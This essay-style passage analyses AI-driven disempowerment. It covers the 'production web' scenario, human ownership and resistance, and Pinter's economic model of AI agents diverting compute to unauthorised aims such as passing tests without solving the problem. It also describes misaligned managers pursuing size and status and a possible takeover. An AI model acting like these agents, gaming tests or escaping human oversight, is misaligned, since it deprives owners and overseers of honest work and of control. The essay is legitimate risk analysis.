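In 2010, share-trading programs from several companies reacted to one another and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes. People stepped in and reversed the damage. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), which classifies the ways AI could harm whole societies, uses this "flash crash" as an example of harm for which nobody in particular is responsible. It then tells a longer story about a "production web", which Critch introduced in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021).

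The story begins with software that helps managers make profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do nearly all of their work, and within a few years software and robots can do almost any job more cheaply than people. Goods get cheaper, dismissed workers receive generous payments, and life improves in almost every country. Companies that keep human staff can't match their competitors' prices, so they automate or close.

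Automated companies prefer to deal with one another because they negotiate faster. Firms in mining, construction, power, freight and manufacturing come to supply each other with everything they need, so production can run without any human input. Auditors can't follow what the companies are doing, and even the companies' own boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them content. By the time everyone agrees that the companies are harmful, people depend on them for basic necessities. The companies continue to use up farmland, drinking water and even oxygen. Shutting them down would mean decades of hardship and possibly famine, and people can't agree on when or how to do it.

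The weakest step in the story is where the companies stop serving people. If people own the companies, the profits belong to people, who will pay a great deal for food and air. Critch and Russell answer that the AI managers learned their goals by imitating human business leaders and ended up pursuing a mixture of profit, size, market share and status. Shareholders usually want size and market share only because they lead to profit. An AI that pursues them for their own sake is misaligned, so the story relies partly on the first account, even though nobody in it seizes power.

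The story could also work with well-aligned managers if competition forced boards to stop supervising them. How quickly that happened would depend on how much supervision slowed growth. Suppose two groups of companies start out equal, and one grows by 20 per cent a year while the other grows by 18 per cent because people check its decisions. After 20 years, the supervised group still has 42 per cent of the combined business. If checking cuts its growth to 10 per cent, it has only 15 per cent. Supervision could therefore survive for decades without a legal requirement if it slowed growth only slightly, but would need a rule that bound every company if it slowed growth a lot.

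Few large companies seem to be preparing for the risks that arise when AI systems interact. *Unmitigated?* (2026) examines how the world's largest companies are responding to various AI risks. Of the 21 finance and insurance companies in its top 100, 48 per cent were responding to the risk of discrimination and 43 per cent to weapons and cyberattacks. None was responding to risks from interactions between AI systems, although experts rated the sector's vulnerability to them as extreme.

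### Ownership, votes and resistance

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that disempowerment is permanent only if people lose influence and have no realistic way of getting it back. They point out that people often delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the rules. For example, a board that lets software set its company's prices can take back the job as long as someone still knows how to do it.

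The law offers several ways to regain control. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, argues that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Governments could also tax AI and give the money to those who lose their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such payments shift the burden onto the state, which gains influence over people who no longer have economic influence over it. That is a real danger, but it depends on how the payments work. A government could more easily cut off a monthly allowance than confiscate shares that millions of citizens own outright.

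Owning shares would help only people who had acquired them while they still had wages. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models an economy that uses workers' savings to pay for investment. In the model, when everyone foresees that wages will fall, it can be optimal to start relying less on those savings before the fall begins. Workers might therefore lose importance as investors while they still earned good wages. Property also depends on courts and police, so even people who legally owned everything would need a state willing to enforce their claims.

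AI might also strengthen people's position. An honest assistant could explain a new law to a voter, help tenants to organise or warn a board that its industry was heading for disaster. Kulveit and colleagues answer that aligning each system with its own instructions isn't enough, because an insurer's AI can serve the insurer perfectly and still help to reduce the public's influence. Alignment may still be useful, but much would depend on whether ordinary people had assistants as capable as those of companies and ministries.

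Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises the more basic objection that gradual scenarios show a society sliding into catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Their feedback loops only make things worse, whereas real societies also push back through protest, politics and dislike of a new technology. People react to what they expect as well as to what has happened, as when a rumour causes a run on a sound bank, so he thinks the expectation of powerful AI could cause a social upheaval before the technology arrives. The pauses of 2026 and the companies' own calls for regulation are small examples of pushing back, but they followed visible incidents, and a slow loss of influence might never produce one.

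Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to weaken resistance, as tobacco companies did for decades by influencing governments and public attitudes. But many governments eventually restricted smoking, so the example also shows that resistance can succeed late. It is unclear whether such a delayed response would still work against an industry that supplied everyone's food and electricity.

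Slow adoption would give opponents more time. In the debate between Cotra and Lee, Lee says that Waymo's driverless technology works but will need years to replace most taxis, because the company has to build factories and win regulators' approval. This is a good reason to doubt that automation will be quick, but it doesn't show how far it will go. Students also choose careers based on what they expect in ten years, so some human skills could disappear before machines are ready to replace them.

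### A safeguard that nobody owns

An AI that needs millions of workers has a strong reason not to kill everyone. This safeguard is accidental, and no company earns anything by keeping it. When a chip factory automates its night shift, the owner saves on wages and gets more output, while everyone else loses a little of the protection that came from being needed. That loss is an externality, like lead pollution from petrol. The two risks are therefore connected, because companies pursuing profit could remove what would have restrained an AI that sought power.

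The pressure to automate is strongest in the industries that matter most to human control, such as chip-making, where TSMC can't keep up with demand. Even companies that design their own chips, such as Google, rely on TSMC to manufacture them. Efforts to build factories in the United States are short of trained workers, and Lee adds that Americans may be less willing than Taiwanese workers to do night shifts. More chips also need more electricity, and there would be strong demand for robots that could build power stations and factories.

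Lee doubts that automating the last 1 per cent of a job will be profitable, but a shortage of workers can make it so. Suppose a system that replaces a factory's last technicians costs $40 million a year and saves $30 million in wages. The factory won't buy it. But if the factory can't find enough technicians and loses $100 million a year in sales as a result, the system becomes worth buying. Whether companies automate the last 1 per cent may therefore depend on how scarce the remaining workers are. This is partly why Cotra's and Lee's forecasts for full self-sufficiency differ by decades.

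Gradual disempowerment would also make a takeover easier by removing people who could refuse orders or run services with the AI switched off. An AI told to make as much profit as possible would also have an open-ended goal. But an AI that was already gaining control of resources legally would have less to gain from seizing them. People could lose control without it ever needing to use force.

### An agent that values profit and something else

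Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, puts a misaligned agent inside a profit-seeking firm. Gabor Pinter works at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, and published the model on 25 November. Each firm gives an AI agent a fixed amount of computing capacity, A. The agent uses a of it for the firm's work and diverts b to a task that the owner never authorised, such as passing a test without solving the problem. It chooses b to maximise

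m × profit(A − b) + ψ log(1 + b/b₀).

The first term is the profit the firm expects to keep, where m is the fraction left after allowing for a possible disaster. The second is the agent's score on the unauthorised task. ψ (psi) is the weight the agent gives that score, and b₀ determines how fast the reward for each extra unit of diversion declines. The owner knows what the agent values but can't control how it uses the capacity.

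Diversion is costly to the agent because it values profit too, and capacity spent on the test earns none. It stops diverting where one more unit would gain it as much score as it lost in profit:

m × marginal profit = ψ/(b₀ + b).

Market prices add to this restraint, an effect Pinter calls price discipline. If every agent diverts more, less useful AI work remains, and each remaining unit becomes more valuable. Because firms use people and AI together, they also want fewer employees, so wages fall. Cheaper labour makes the remaining AI work more profitable still, which means that workers' own lower pay provides part of their protection. In Pinter's main example, if all agents halved their useful work, the marginal profit on it would rise by 59 per cent at unchanged wages and by 74 per cent once wages had fallen.

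The restraint weakens when diversion harms other firms, as the attack on Hugging Face did. Let X be total diversion across the economy. The chance of a disaster that hits every firm is

q = 1 − e^(−ξX),

where ξ (xi) measures how dangerous diversion is. If firms keep a fraction ρ (rho) of their income after a disaster, the fraction they expect to keep overall is m = 1 − (1 − ρ)q. More diversion lowers m, so useful work becomes less rewarding to the agent. Its test score keeps its full value, because the agent has passed the test whether or not a disaster follows. If m fell by half in the example above, the 74 per cent rise in marginal profit would become a 13 per cent fall.

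Pinter compares the two forces with a single number,

Γ = η ÷ [(1 − γ)/a + 1/(b₀ + b)].

Here η (eta) is the proportional fall in m from one more unit of diversion, and γ (gamma) measures how strongly output responds to useful AI work. The first term in the brackets is the growing value of useful work as it becomes scarce, and the second is the declining appeal of the test score. When Γ (capital gamma) is below 1, the risk of disaster multiplies any increase in diversion by 1/(1 − Γ), but the increase stays limited. When Γ is above 1, the risk outweighs both restraints.

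The same economy can therefore settle in very different states. Pinter gives an example with three possible outcomes, in which a disaster destroys 99 per cent of income. The last two columns follow from his formulas.

| Capacity diverted | Chance of disaster | Income firms expect to keep |
|---|---|---|
| About 3% | 14% | 86% |
| About 35% | 83% | 18% |
| About 87% | 99% | 2% |

The middle outcome is unstable because a small error in agents' expectations pushes the economy away from it. The other two sustain themselves. If agents expect little diversion, honest work pays, so they divert little. If they expect a disaster, future profit is worth almost nothing to them, so they pursue the test score instead. A disaster can therefore happen without any agent wanting it or conspiring with others.

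Firms in the one-sector model also tend to install too much AI. Each owner anticipates what its own agent will do but ignores how its choice of capacity affects wages and the risk to everyone else. In one example, firms install 1 unit of capacity when 0.86 would be best for people. With two industries, firms can instead install too little. More AI in the industry that makes devices can make software scarcer and more valuable, which draws software agents back to useful work. A tax on AI capacity can therefore help in one industry and do harm in another.

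One of Pinter's extensions bears on gradual disempowerment. When the share of tasks that need people falls from 65 to 55 per cent and AI capacity stays the same, output rises by about 5 per cent and wages fall by about 11 per cent. The agents also divert less capacity, 6.6 per cent instead of 11.4, because useful AI work has become more rewarding. Progress on the first account's problem, the agents' misbehaviour, can therefore go together with the second account's harm, workers losing ground. If firms responded by installing more AI, the improvement in the agents' behaviour could disappear.

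As automation approached completion, market prices would do less to discourage AI agents from diverting capacity away from useful work. In this version of the model, a 10 per cent fall in useful AI work raises the marginal return to it by about 7 per cent when people do 65 per cent of the tasks, but by only half a per cent when they do 5 per cent. An agent would still lose profit by diverting capacity, but the profit lost on each further unit would barely rise.

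The model is theoretical, and nobody has measured its most important quantities. Pinter asked four AI systems for plausible values and collected twelve sets of answers. Their central estimates imply that agents would divert 1 to 7 per cent of capacity, with a 0.1 to 1.3 per cent yearly chance of disaster and no second, worse outcome. This is weak evidence because it rests on AI systems' opinions about AI systems. The model also assumes that an agent cares about its firm's profit and otherwise wants only to pass tests. An agent that wanted lasting control might see a disaster for its rivals as a gain.

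Owners in the model can pay for checks, such as hidden tests that make cheating less rewarding. Pinter finds that extra checking on its own doesn't always leave people better off, because wages rise as more useful work is done, which makes further useful work less profitable. But people would gain if all firms moved a little of their spending from AI capacity to checking. Useful output would hardly change at first, while diversion and the risk of disaster would fall. A firm acting alone has less reason to do this, since most of the reduction in risk would benefit others.
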